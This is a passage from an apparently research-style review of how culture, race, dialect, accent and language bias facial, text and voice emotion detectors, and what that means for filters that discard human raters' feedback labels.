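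### How much a face says about a feeling

The idea of display rules assumes that an emotion would show on the face if nothing held it back. Researchers still disagree about how reliably it would. Those who think the link is reliable can point to a study led by the psychologist Alan Cowen, in which a neural network learned to recognise facial expressions in videos from around the world. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) reported that people in different regions use even subtle expressions in similar social situations. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary local customs. However, the researchers compared faces with situations, so the study doesn't show what anyone in the videos felt.

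Later work by Cowen's group did ask people about their feelings. Hume AI, which Cowen founded, reports that people in different cultures described similar emotional experiences but differed notably in how intense their facial expressions were. The company has a commercial interest in finding that faces are informative. If expressions differ in intensity across cultures, a filter with an intensity threshold could discard more labels from some cultures than from others, even when people report similar feelings.

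*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviews the research and argues that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. People express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and the same facial movements can accompany different emotions. Keltner and Cordaro, who defend universal expressions, agree in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression.

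Amusement should be an easy case, since people often smile or laugh when something is funny. Reisenzein (2013) lists four studies that compared how amused people said they were by a film with how much they smiled or laughed. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. Squaring them shows that the two measures share about 10% to 32% of their variation.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Across a huge number of videos, an expression may go with a certain situation all over the world and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment. Cowen's evidence concerns the pattern across many people, but an affect filter has to be right about the individual rater whose label it is about to discard. On that question, Barrett and colleagues have the stronger argument.

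Cultural norms also affect the detector through the people who label its training data. In *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information*, Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024) showed computer-generated faces making random movements to 60 East Asian and 60 Western European viewers. In each of 2,400 trials, the viewer named the emotion, if the face seemed to show one, and rated its intensity. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the facial movements that one culture associated with each emotion and tested it on those from the other culture. For anger, the classifier judged intensity well across cultures but identified the emotion poorly. The reverse was true for happiness, surprise and sadness.

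If a detector learns from Western European viewers' judgments, it might register that an East Asian rater's face looks intense but mistake anger for another emotion, or another emotion for anger. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues studied what viewers expect to see and did not film angry people.

Observers also seem to apply their own display rules to other people. Matsumoto and colleagues asked observers from different cultures to judge how strong an expression looked and how strongly the person felt. The observers' own display rules accounted for 69% of the cultural differences in their ratings. An observer who assumes that people hide their feelings may label a slight frown as serious anger, and a detector trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

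Expressions may have something like regional dialects. *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana* describes a study of posed expressions in Quebec and Gabon. Fear, embarrassment and disgust looked similar in both places, but people used different muscles to show serenity, shame and contempt. A filter meant to detect contempt could miss it in one group even if nobody was hiding their feelings.

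### Which raters each filter would affect

Which raters the filter harms depends on what it flags. Suppose that people feel anger on a scale from 0 to 10, that each shows a fixed fraction k of it, and that the detector measures the anger they show without error. A filter that flags visible anger above 4 will flag anyone whose felt anger is above 4/k. A rater who shows 80% of their anger is flagged when they feel more than 5. A rater who shows 40% would have to feel more than 10, which the scale does not allow, so the filter never flags them.

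Now suppose the filter looks for flatness and flags anyone whose visible interest in the task is below 2, which means anyone whose actual interest is below 2/k. The expressive rater needs an interest of at least 2.5 to keep their labels, and the restrained rater needs at least 5. Restraint made the second rater less likely to be flagged by the anger filter, but it makes them more likely to be flagged by this one.

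The anger and flatness filters make different kinds of error. In the example, everyone the anger filter flags is angry, but its sensitivity is higher for expressive raters. It discards the labels they give while angry and keeps those of equally angry people who hide it. If the anger was a reasonable response to an insulting answer, the expressive group loses labels that the developer should have kept. The flatness filter has a higher false positive rate for restrained raters, and many of those it flags are paying attention. How many labels each group loses also depends on how often its members are angry or bored.

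A rater who masks anger with a smile may pass both filters, because the anger filter detects no anger and the flatness filter detects a lively face. The Japanese students in Friesen's experiment might have passed for this reason, at least while the experimenter was in the room. So a developer needs to know how raters restrain their expressions as well as how much. Matsumoto lists as an open question which cultures favor playing emotions down, showing none or masking them.

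It is harder to predict which countries would lose the most labels to an anger filter. The 32-country questionnaire and the brow-furrowing data suggest that raters in individualist countries would lose more. The survey by Yeung and colleagues instead suggests that raters in less developed countries would, because they hold back less negative emotion, and many of those countries are collectivist. For a filter that reads faces, the brow-furrowing study deserves more weight because it measured people's faces rather than relying on their memories. But its participants were watching advertisements, which give people little reason to be angry, so the evidence is weak.

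The evidence that a flatness filter would affect some countries more than others is somewhat stronger. In research facilities, people in Indonesia, India, Japan, Thailand and China all spent less than 4% of the advertisement smiling. *Multinational Study of Cultural Display Rules*, which compared 23 countries, found that people in cultures that emphasise social order tended to suppress their emotions more. A vendor that watches its raters in an office in one of those five countries and discards labels from blank-looking people would probably lose more good labels than one that did the same in the United States. The prediction is much less certain for raters working at home, where the smiling pattern reversed.

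Comparing each rater with their own usual expression would correct for a constant habit, but not for a rule that applies only around certain people. If a rater's baseline comes from a week of working alone and a supervisor then joins the video call, the rater may look less expressive for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Why a country's average does not describe a rater

All these predictions concern group averages, which may not hold for the individuals a filter acts on. The clearest example is *Idiocentric and allocentric differences in emotional expression*, in which Matsumoto and Kupperbusch repeated Friesen's design with European Americans only. They sorted participants by how individualist or collectivist their personal values were and secretly filmed them watching positive and negative films. When an experimenter was present, the more collectivist participants masked their negative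 feelings, as the Japanese students had, but the more individualist ones did not. The collectivist participants also masked their positive feelings. A comparison by nationality or ethnicity would have put all the participants in the same group.

Ethnic groups within a country can also differ, though there is less evidence for this and it mostly concerns how people judge expressions. *Emotion perception across cultures* notes that Americans tend to rate the same expression as more intense than Japanese people do, and that earlier work found such differences between ethnic groups within one country. These findings are more relevant to the people who label a detector's training data than to the raters it monitors.

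Studies that compare countries do little to fill this gap. Matsumoto's 1990 comparison included no Americans of Asian descent, so it cannot show whether Asian American raters would resemble the Japanese students, the other Americans or neither. Some people, including many autistic people, also mask their feelings for reasons that have little to do with nationality.

Setting a different threshold for each country to account for cultural differences could make matters worse for a reserved American or an expressive Japanese rater. If the flatness threshold is stricter for Americans because Americans smile more on average, the filter will flag a reserved American whose expression would have passed under the Japanese threshold.

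## Checking facial-expression detectors for errors by race and skin tone

A detector can give two raters different scores for the same expression. If it classifies one group's resting faces as angry more often than another's, an affect filter will discard more of that group's labels even when nobody is angry and everybody follows the same display rules. Audits have found racial differences in several detectors, but few audits report each group's false positive rate, which a developer would need to predict how many labels each group loses.

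### Where errors enter during training

Researchers often find a detector's training photographs by searching the web for emotion words. Annotators label each photograph with an emotion, and a neural network learns to reproduce those labels. The detector can misread expressions in some groups because of who is in the photographs, who labelled them, or what led people to make those faces.

*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) examined four widely used collections of face pictures, including the two best known, AffectNet and RAF-DB. About 59% of the faces were White, 13.5% Asian, 8.3% Black and 1.9% Indian. Happy faces made up 42% of the total and angry ones 8%, so only about 0.6% were angry Black faces. A network trained on these pictures has few examples to learn how an angry Black face differs from a neutral one.

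These percentages are rough because the program DeepFace assigned the races. Hosseini and colleagues argue that its mistakes affect all groups equally and so don't distort their comparisons, but this is doubtful. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that DeepFace gets race right for 68% of the faces in a standard test set, and that a rival program is right for 93.7% of White faces but only 75.4% of others.

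Annotators labelled about 7% of Black faces angry, compared with 8% of White faces and 11% of Middle Eastern faces. The labels could still be biased, since nobody knows how many people in each group really looked angry. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) cites research in which people judged expressions more negatively when they saw the person as belonging to another race. Khan and Stinson hoped to look for such bias in the labels of AffectNet and RAF-DB, but only 4% of the images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones, which was too few to test.

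Khan and Stinson also judged 46.5% of 381 AffectNet images and 35.3% of 380 RAF-DB images to be posed, although both collections are supposed to show natural expressions. The rough signs they used were a smile without raised cheeks, a recognisable actor in a film scene, a plain single-colour background, or someone looking straight at the camera under what seemed to be studio lighting. The samples contained equal numbers of each emotion, so the percentages do not describe the full collections, in which happy faces are much more common.

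Detectors tend to do worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones, and raters at work are not posing. A detector's published accuracy may therefore overstate how accurate it is on raters. The gap could be larger for some groups than for others if unposed expressions vary with culture, as research on display rules suggests.

### Two commercial detectors in 2018

The best-known audit, Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), ran official NBA portraits through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. These portraits suit an audit because the players are men of similar age and build, wear similar clothes and look at the camera. Rhue reported in The Conversation that across 400 portraits, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as White players on average, and Face API scored them as three times as contemptuous.

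Face++ gave Black players higher anger scores than White players however much they smiled. For example, it gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White, almost the same smile score (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100), but it scored Collison's expression as 27% angry and Hayward's as 0.13% angry. Face API, by contrast, scored Black players as more contemptuous mainly when their expressions were ambiguous, and the difference shrank as their smiles widened.

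An anger filter with a threshold of 20% would have discarded a label from Collison and kept one from Hayward. It would not necessarily have flagged Black players twice as often, even if their average anger score was twice as high. An average can double because a few people score very high or because everyone's score rises slightly but stays under the threshold, and only the first causes extra flags.

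Face API's pattern is more worrying for preference labelling because few people smile broadly while comparing two explanations, so most raters' faces will be ambiguous most of the time. However, Face API's contempt scores would not have affected a filter that used only anger scores.

The Microsoft results describe a feature that is no longer generally available. In June 2022, Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that Face API would stop inferring emotions. New customers lost access that month, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. The company cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the difficulty of generalising the link between expression and feeling across regions and demographic groups. It kept the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI. The University of Maryland's *Is Race a Factor in Facial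 Recognition Tech?* (2022) mentions the withdrawal alongside Rhue's findings, but Microsoft's announcement does not name her audit.

Other companies still provide emotion detection. Face++'s *Emotion Recognition* page offers customers confidence scores for several emotions, and Amazon's image-analysis service does too. AWS's *Emotion* documentation warns that the result is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state" and that customers should not use it as one, but an affect filter would use it that way.

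### Smiling and neutral faces that detectors called negative

Khan and Stinson's audit covers more groups than Rhue's and uses detectors that anyone can examine. They ran two leading detectors, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 images that annotators had labeled by perceived race. They aimed to sample 50 faces for every combination of perceived race and predicted emotion, and ended up with 2,650.

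Next they looked at the faces a detector had labeled as angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, and noted whether the person was smiling or had a neutral expression. Their definitions do not allow a face to be both, so the last column of the table adds the two figures.

| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
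| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |

More than half of the White faces that the detectors called negative were smiling or neutral, and the detectors did worse on every other group in the table. The differences from White faces were statistically significant, except in the share of smiling faces among Latino and Middle Eastern faces called negative. Of the Middle Eastern faces called negative, 51.4% were neutral. When Khan and Stinson grouped the faces by skin tone instead, the discrepancy was larger for darker skin.

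Neutral faces deserve more attention than smiling ones because a rater who is reading carefully probably looks neutral. A detector that mistakes neutral faces for negative ones will therefore make errors during routine rating.

### From flagged faces to false positive rates

In the table, 33% of the Black faces that the detectors flagged as negative were smiling. This does not mean that the detectors wrongly flag 33% of smiling Black people. Nor is it a false positive rate, which would be a share of everyone whose expression was not negative, flagged or not.

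The two can differ completely. For example, a detector might have a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 5% for everyone, and score 1,000 faces from each of two groups.

- In Group 1, 200 faces are truly negative. The detector flags 140 of them, plus 40 of the other 800. Wrong flags make up 40 of 180, or 22%.
- In Group 2, 120 faces are truly negative. The detector flags 84 of them, plus 44 of the other 880. Wrong flags make up 44 of 128, or 34%.

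These shares are close to the ones for smiling White and Black faces, yet the detector is equally likely to flag a non-negative face in either group. The shares differ only because different numbers of people looked negative to begin with. Group 2 has the higher share of wrong flags but loses fewer faces in total. Using 33% as a false positive rate to calculate discarded labels would therefore give a meaningless answer.

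To convert one figure into the other, let w be the share of a group's flags that are wrong, r the share of the group's faces that the detector flags, and b the share that truly show the emotion. The false positive rate is

w × r / (1 − b).

Khan and Stinson report w but not r or b. Someone could get r and b by running the same detectors on all of FairFace, counting the flags for each race, and checking a random sample of the unflagged faces by hand. If the filter targets anger, the count should include only anger. Khan and Stinson drew up to 50 faces for each predicted emotion, which gave contempt about as much weight as anger, however rarely the detectors predicted contempt. A developer would also need pictures of raters at work, because most people in FairFace are smiling.

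Even without these numbers, I would not expect the groups' false positive rates to turn out equal.

The detectors probably have a higher false positive rate for Black faces, but the size of the difference is unknown. If their sensitivity and false positive rate were the same for Black and White faces, the gap between 84.2% and 56.1% would require truly negative expressions to be about four times as common among the White faces, which is hard to believe of ordinary photographs.

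Hosseini and colleagues come closer to the right measure with a false positive rate for neutral faces, but it covers all races together. The seven networks they trained or fine-tuned each classed between 2.5% and 4.7% of neutral faces as angry. The share of faces each network classed as angry varied by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points across races. The annotators' labels vary by about as much, from roughly 6% angry among Asian faces to 11% among Middle Eastern ones, so a network that matched the labels perfectly would produce a similar gap.

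Overall accuracy is even less useful for this purpose because it counts all errors alike, while an anger filter discards a label when the program mistakes a calm face for an angry one but not when it mistakes an angry face for a calm one. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* tested two programs on photographs whose emotion every human judge had agreed on. FaceReader, a commercial program, correctly classified all 89 Caucasian faces but only 85% of 173 East Asian ones. DeepFace correctly classified 87% of the Caucasian faces and 71% of the East Asian ones. These gaps are large for such easy pictures, but the two groups of faces came from different collections, so lighting or posing may account for part of them.

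### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

A developer building a filter today might skip specialised detectors and show video frames to a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. Studies disagree about how race affects these models' errors, partly because the studies use very different pictures.

Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on choosing which of four words best describes what a person is thinking or feeling, given an image of only their eyes. On a version with people of several races, GPT-4o scored higher than the average human but was more accurate for White faces than for non-White ones. The 400 human participants showed no significant difference. GPT-4o also tended to repeat the same wrong answer across runs, much more than people did. A developer therefore could not fix its errors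 by averaging several scores for each frame, and a rater whose face it misreads could be flagged repeatedly.

In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) ran GPT-4o on the same multiracial test and on the original, in which every face is White. Its accuracy was 90% on the all-White test and 83% on the multiracial one. Human accuracy fell even further, from 71% to 62%, so GPT-4o's drop may reflect a harder test rather than another racial gap. Strachan and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared White and non-White faces within one test.

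A third study, *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 672 photographs of 43 actors making standard expressions. It found no significant difference in accuracy by the actors' race. This is encouraging, but with only 43 actors the study could have missed a moderate difference, and deliberate, textbook expressions leave little room for the ambiguity that caused trouble in Rhue's audit.

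An overall score can hide differences that appear for particular emotions. *From Bias to Balance*, which benchmarked four models including GPT-4o and Gemini, reports that anger was mistaken for disgust 2.1 times as often in Black women as in White women. This error would cause a filter for anger alone to miss more angry Black women, but a filter for any negative emotion would still flag them.

Results from one set of pictures may not carry over to another. GPT-4o did very well on the eyes test, but in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which used several standard collections, it and its successor GPT-5 both scored below 25% overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 60%.

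It is therefore too early to say that the gap has narrowed. Newer models do well on clear, posed expressions whatever the person's race, but GPT-4o showed a gap on subtler ones, and all the models in these studies now have successors. Measuring a trend would require audits that used the same pictures and the same measure at different dates, and no two of these did. Running Rhue's 400 portraits through current models would be an inexpensive way to start.

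### What it costs to reduce the gap

*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) tested how bias passes from data to detector by deliberately skewing collections of faces and training models on them. The skewed data made the models less accurate and less fair. If this holds in general, a developer who starts with badly unbalanced data can improve both accuracy and fairness at once, though people often assume that making a detector fairer makes it less accurate.

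The seven networks that Hosseini and colleagues compared show no consistent trade-off either. The study's racial bias score runs from 0 to 100 and averages four measures of unequal treatment.

| Network | Average accuracy | Racial bias score |
|---|---|---|
| POSTER | 62.4% | 21.8 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 28.3 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 22.1 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 20.2 |

Replacing ViT with POSTER, a network designed for facial expressions, would improve accuracy and reduce bias. Switching from POSTER to CLIP would reduce bias slightly more but lower accuracy by 15 points, which is too large a loss for so small a gain. In this comparison, a developer who picked the most accurate network would also get fairly low bias. A developer who considered only ViT and ResNet would have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

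Better training data may not be enough to remove bias. Hosseini and colleagues review studies in which detectors stayed biased after researchers balanced or augmented the training images, and one in which networks focused less on the relevant parts of darker-skinned faces. These results do not contradict *Biased Heritage*, since removing a skew can help without removing every difference.

Some of the gap may come from image quality rather than the network. When Microsoft investigated errors in its face service that had looked like unfairness, it traced some of them to dark or blurred images, and it acknowledged that poor images can be more common in some demographic groups. That finding was about matching faces to identities, not reading emotions, but raters who work from home also have very different cameras and lighting. Before retraining the detector, a vendor could give every rater the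 same webcam and lamp and check whether the groups' false positive rates move closer together.

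## Checking text and voice detectors for errors by dialect, accent and language

Many people who give feedback never appear on camera, so an affect filter for their labels would often have to analyze their writing. The evidence is also strongest for text. One audit measured the false positive rate for anger separately for two groups, which most audits of face detectors did not do.

### An audit of tweets from Los Angeles

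*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion detectors on African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and General American English (GAE). AAVE is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many, but not all, African Americans speak. GAE is American English without noticeable ethnic or regional features, as often heard in the media.

They started with 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 and removed very short ones and those with links, which left 2.7 million. A program then gave each tweet a dialect density score by rating features of AAVE from 0 to 1 and averaging the ratings. These features included "ain't", the habitual "be" in "I be out every Friday" and the missing verb in "She a nurse". Tweets from neighbourhoods with more African American residents scored higher (correlation 0.68), so the score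 tracks the dialect, although it can't show who wrote a particular tweet.

Next, the researchers drew 875 tweets, about half of them dense in AAVE. Twelve annotators, including four of the study's authors, marked seven emotions as absent, slightly present or strongly present. Only the three African American annotators who spoke AAVE decided the reference labels for the AAVE-dense tweets, while all twelve contributed to the labels for the rest. This matters because a false positive rate depends on who decides what counts as angry. White readers may see "You're a fool" as an insult, but among African Americans it often signals banter.

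SpanEmo, a popular text detector, found anger in 25% of the GAE tweets that were not angry and in 60% of the AAVE-dense ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, made far fewer of these mistakes, at 12% overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on AAVE as on GAE. The separate rates were probably about 7% and 21%. (SpanEmo's overall rate of 37% implies that about two thirds of the non-angry tweets were in GAE, and the same split gives GPT-4o-mini's two rates.)

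Out of 100 calm messages, SpanEmo would wrongly flag 35 more if they were in AAVE, and GPT-4o-mini about 14 more. GPT-4o-mini would therefore do less harm, but a developer who compared the two only by ratio would choose SpanEmo, because GPT-4o-mini's ratio is worse.

GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in AAVE. This would not affect an anger filter, but a flatness filter might classify a cheerful message as bored. A developer who selects strongly positive conversations for training, as Nam and colleagues suggest, would collect fewer from AAVE speakers.

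The usual summary of a detector's accuracy, an average over all emotions, hid GPT-4o-mini's extra mistakes about anger in AAVE. On average, 55% of the emotions it detected were really there, compared with 57% in AAVE-dense tweets. It found 70% of the emotions present overall and 69% in AAVE-dense tweets. The averages were similar because it made fewer mistakes of some other kinds in AAVE, such as finding joy that wasn't there.

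The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the gap. Three AAVE speakers cannot represent everyone who speaks the dialect, and a quarter of the AAVE-dense tweets had only one annotator. Tweets in the other half of the dataset had more than three on average, so the two halves differ in how they were labelled as well as in dialect. However, the gap is unlikely to come from the AAVE speakers being reluctant to label tweets as angry, since they reported more anger than the other annotators and agreed with each other more about anger than about any other emotion.

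The very low cut-off is another weakness. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it at 0.05 or above. A filter with a higher cut-off would make fewer false detections in both dialects, and the gap between them might widen or narrow. But GPT-4o-mini, which names emotions directly without a cut-off, also had a gap.

Both detectors are now old, and the tweets are older. Tweets also differ from chatbot feedback because people write them for friends and strangers. A user complaining to a chatbot may write more plainly, and paid raters may switch to GAE when they explain their choices to an employer. That would reduce false flags, but only because those raters had changed how they write.

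### Swearing as a stand-in for anger

Part of the gap seems to come from profanity. Dorn and colleagues ran regressions to see which features of AAVE were associated with each emotion label. Two of the features involve words that many readers find offensive. One is the n-word, which speakers may use in a friendly way. The other is "ass", which only adds emphasis in phrases such as "some random-ass bar" and works like a pronoun in phrases such as "I divorced his ass".

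On average, this use of "ass" had a coefficient of 0.24 in the detectors' labels and 0.17 in the AAVE speakers' labels. For the n-word, the coefficients were 0.20 and 0.17. Annotators who did not speak AAVE relied on the n-word more than the detectors or the AAVE speakers did, with a coefficient of 0.29. A detector trained on labels from such annotators could easily learn to treat the word as a sign of hostility.

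These differences are modest. Together, the dialect features in the regressions explain only 15% to 27% of the variation in the detectors' anger labels, so swearing alone can't account for them.

Dialect would probably matter more for a simple word list, such as the one in Claude Code that matches profanity and insults. A language model can take the rest of the sentence into account, but a list that contains "ass" will always match "random-ass bar". Users who swear out of habit or for emphasis would get more false flags than users who don't, and if that habit is more common in one dialect, its speakers would be flagged wrongly more often. This is an inference, because nobody has published a comparison of such a list's errors by dialect. Comparing each user's swearing with their own usual rate would remove some of the problem.

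Word lists are also poor at finding frustration. The NRC lexicon, which Dorn and colleagues tested, agreed with human annotators hardly more than chance would predict. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) cites earlier work in which keyword rules caught only a small fraction of users' frustration. A developer who filtered labels with a word list would keep most of the frustrated users' labels and discard some from people who were only using colourful language.

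### Newer language models and the same message in two dialects

The tweets in the Los Angeles audit differed in subject as well as dialect. If people used AAVE more when they wrote about quarrels, the subject could lead detectors to find more anger in it. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided this problem by writing 20 short messages in standard American English and then rewriting each with the grammar of AAVE while keeping the content the same.

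Between January and March 2026, 19 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each message as angry or not. All 19 labeled the African American Vernacular English (AAVE) versions angry more often. The gap averaged 15 percentage points and was statistically significant for nine models. Eighteen models also labeled the AAVE versions toxic more often.

Profanity can't explain this gap, because the rewriting rules added no swear words. They changed only things like verb forms, double negatives and "-in'" for "-ing". A detector that ignored profanity would therefore probably still treat the two dialects differently.

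Because all 20 messages expressed confrontation or frustration, the 15-point gap does not measure a difference in false positive rates. Some of the extra flags on the AAVE versions may have been correct, in which case the models missed anger in the standard versions. Either way, when two users send the same complaint, a filter using these models is more likely to discard the label from the one who writes in AAVE.

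Names had much less effect than dialect. In a separate experiment, Törnberg put different first names into otherwise identical self-introductions. Models rated people with typically Black names as aggressive about 1 percentage point more often than people with typically White names, and they rated people with Arab names as angry slightly less often. Hiding users' names from a text filter would therefore leave the larger dialect effect in place.

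Twenty messages is a very small sample, and they were produced by applying rules rather than by people who speak the dialect. The Los Angeles audit used real tweets and had AAVE speakers as judges, but it had no matched pairs. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is good evidence that text detectors find more anger in AAVE. The models in the 2026 experiment already have successors, and searches found no test of the newest ones. All 19 models, from nine organisations, showed a gap in the same direction, so it would be surprising if the next generation had none.

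### What voice models do with a frustrated voice

Developers who offer spoken conversations could give the audio directly to a language model that accepts sound. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues tested how well eight such models recognise frustration. They made four synthetic recordings of each of 353 ordinary tasks, such as science and mathematics questions, pairing neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They told the models to ignore the words and say whether the voice sounded neutral or frustrated.

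Seven of the eight models could recognise strong emotion. On a separate set of recordings by actors, they labelled 73% to 100% of the intensely angry clips as frustrated and none of the neutral ones. But when the words were neutral and the voice was only mildly frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips as frustrated. When the words were frustrated and the voice was neutral, the models labelled 40% to 75% of the clips as frustrated, even though they had been instructed to ignore the words.

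A filter built on these models would in practice depend on a rater's words rather than tone of voice, unless the rater was shouting. It would keep the labels of raters who sound irritated but speak politely, and discard those of raters who say they are fed up. Any tendency to overestimate anger in AAVE wording could then affect spoken feedback too, though nobody has tested this.

Specialised voice detectors did little better. For emotion2vec+, neutral was the top label for 82% of the clips with a frustrated voice. Another detector was tested on pairs of frustrated and neutral recordings of the same sentence, and it gave the frustrated voice a higher arousal score in 76% of pairs. But the average difference was small, and a filter would not have the neutral recording for comparison.

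A developer might respond by lowering the threshold until the filter catches mild frustration. In a listening test, ten people heard short excerpts and labelled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. A detector that performed as well as these listeners would miss nearly half of the mildly frustrated raters and flag a quarter of the calm ones. With so many false flags, even a moderate difference between groups would make the filter discard many good labels from one of them.

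At their current settings, by contrast, the models almost never flag neutral speech with neutral words, so a filter using them would discard few labels from calm raters. This result comes only from the study's recordings, which used 55 preset English voices. Real frustration may sound different, and Luo and colleagues did not compare accents.

### Accent, ethnicity and sex in voice detectors

Searches found no audit comparing how often voice detectors wrongly label speech as angry in one accent versus another. The nearest evidence on race comes from *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* by Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), who trained two detectors on recordings of actors and estimated how much each speaker's race, ethnicity, sex and age contributed to the errors.

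For anger, race contributed the most, and the detectors made larger errors on speakers who weren't White. Its contributions were small, at 0.075 for one detector and 0.060 for the other. The largest contribution in the study was 0.180, for sex in judgements of happiness, where the detector made larger errors on men.

It is unclear how this would affect a filter, because the error measure combines missed anger with false detections. An anger filter would discard too few labels from speakers who aren't White if most of the errors were missed anger, and too many if most were false detections. Ogunnubi and colleagues also divided the recordings at random, so the detectors were probably trained and tested on the same actors. Both the errors and the differences between groups could be larger for raters whose voices weren't in the training data.

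Differences between men and women are better documented but inconsistent. *Emo-bias* (2024) found that detectors trained on two Chinese collections tended to associate men's voices with negative emotion and women's with positive emotion, so a filter for negative emotion would flag more men. The size of the gap varied with the training data and the emotion. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the false positive rates of five speech models differed between men and women by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points, averaged over seven emotions and three languages. A developer can't assume that a detector favours the same sex in every language.

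Accent affects other voice-model tasks. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial models on spoken questions. One of them, gpt-realtime-2, answered 93.8% correctly when the speaker had a General American accent and 88.1% when the accent was Mandarin. The other had a similar gap. The paper compared recognition of speaking style by gender but not by accent, so it does not show whether the models also misjudge emotion more often in some accents.

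A filter can also transcribe speech and run a text detector on the transcript, so transcription errors could change the emotion it detects. This problem seems to be shrinking for English. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found that Whisper-large-v3, a common transcription model, got about 10% of words wrong for Black speakers and 9% for White speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. An older model, Wav2Vec2, got 42% wrong for Black speakers. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that two recent speech models transcribed all the tested accents about equally well, getting 6% to 9% of words wrong. But an accurate transcript of AAVE is still in AAVE, so better transcription doesn't fix the text detector's own errors.

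Developers who want to fill the gap on accents could start with the tests published with *Testing Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023). These check for differences by accent and sex, and whether the results change with the microphone or background noise. The microphone and noise tests matter for raters who work from home, because the effects of a noisy room could be mistaken for a difference between groups.

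### Raters who speak other languages

A vendor with raters in several countries may want one detector for all of them. Pang and colleagues tested five speech models on matched dialogue in English, German and Japanese. The table shows how often each model picked the right emotion out of seven from speech alone.

| Model | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 54.8% | 38.4% | 26.7% |
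| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 49.1% | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 44.3% | 28.2% | 27.5% |
| Voxtral Mini | 38.8% | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Ultravox | 32.5% | 25.6% | 17.8% |

Four of the five models did best in English and worst in Japanese. Kimi-Audio, the best in English, was right half as often in Japanese. Voxtral Mini did best in Japanese and worst in English, so poor results in Japanese are not inevitable. Some of the gap may come from the labels, since the dataset keeps the emotion labels of the original English dialogue, and a Japanese voice actor may have delivered a line differently.

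As with face detectors, overall accuracy can't show how many calm raters an anger filter would flag, and the study does not give false positive rates for anger alone.

A voice detector can produce false flags when it applies one language's vocal habits to another. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the pitch of acted speech. In the German and English recordings, average pitch was highest in angry speech, though the differences between emotions in English were not statistically significant. In the Mandarin recordings, it was highest in happy speech. A detector that learned from German speakers to associate high pitch with anger could mistake a happy Mandarin speaker for an angry one. However, the German recordings all came from one actor, so they may reflect that actor's habits more than the language.

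The same study suggests that the problem can be fixed where suitable recordings exist. Human listeners recognised emotion in an unfamiliar language better than the models did, but after additional training in the target language, the models came close to native listeners. The researchers used only 1,600 recordings per language, which a large vendor could collect.

A detector that works in a country's main language may fail on its dialects. In *Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024), German listeners recognised emotion well in standard Mandarin but much less well in the Tianjin dialect, which has different tones and intonation. Chinese listeners also found emotion harder to recognise in the Tianjin speech. If native listeners struggle, the people who label a detector's training data will probably make the same mistakes.

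*AfriBED* (2026) tested models on Bemba and Nyanja, two southern African languages with little recorded speech, and every model transcribed native speakers better than non-native ones. We found no audit of emotion detection in a language with so little data, so a vendor that recruits raters in these languages would have no published error rate to rely on.

Many raters work in English as a second language, but we found only one small test of how a voice detector performs on second-language speakers. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, asked 24 native Danish speakers to say "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry and calm voice, in English and in Danish. A detector trained on English speech came about equally close to the intended emotion in both languages.

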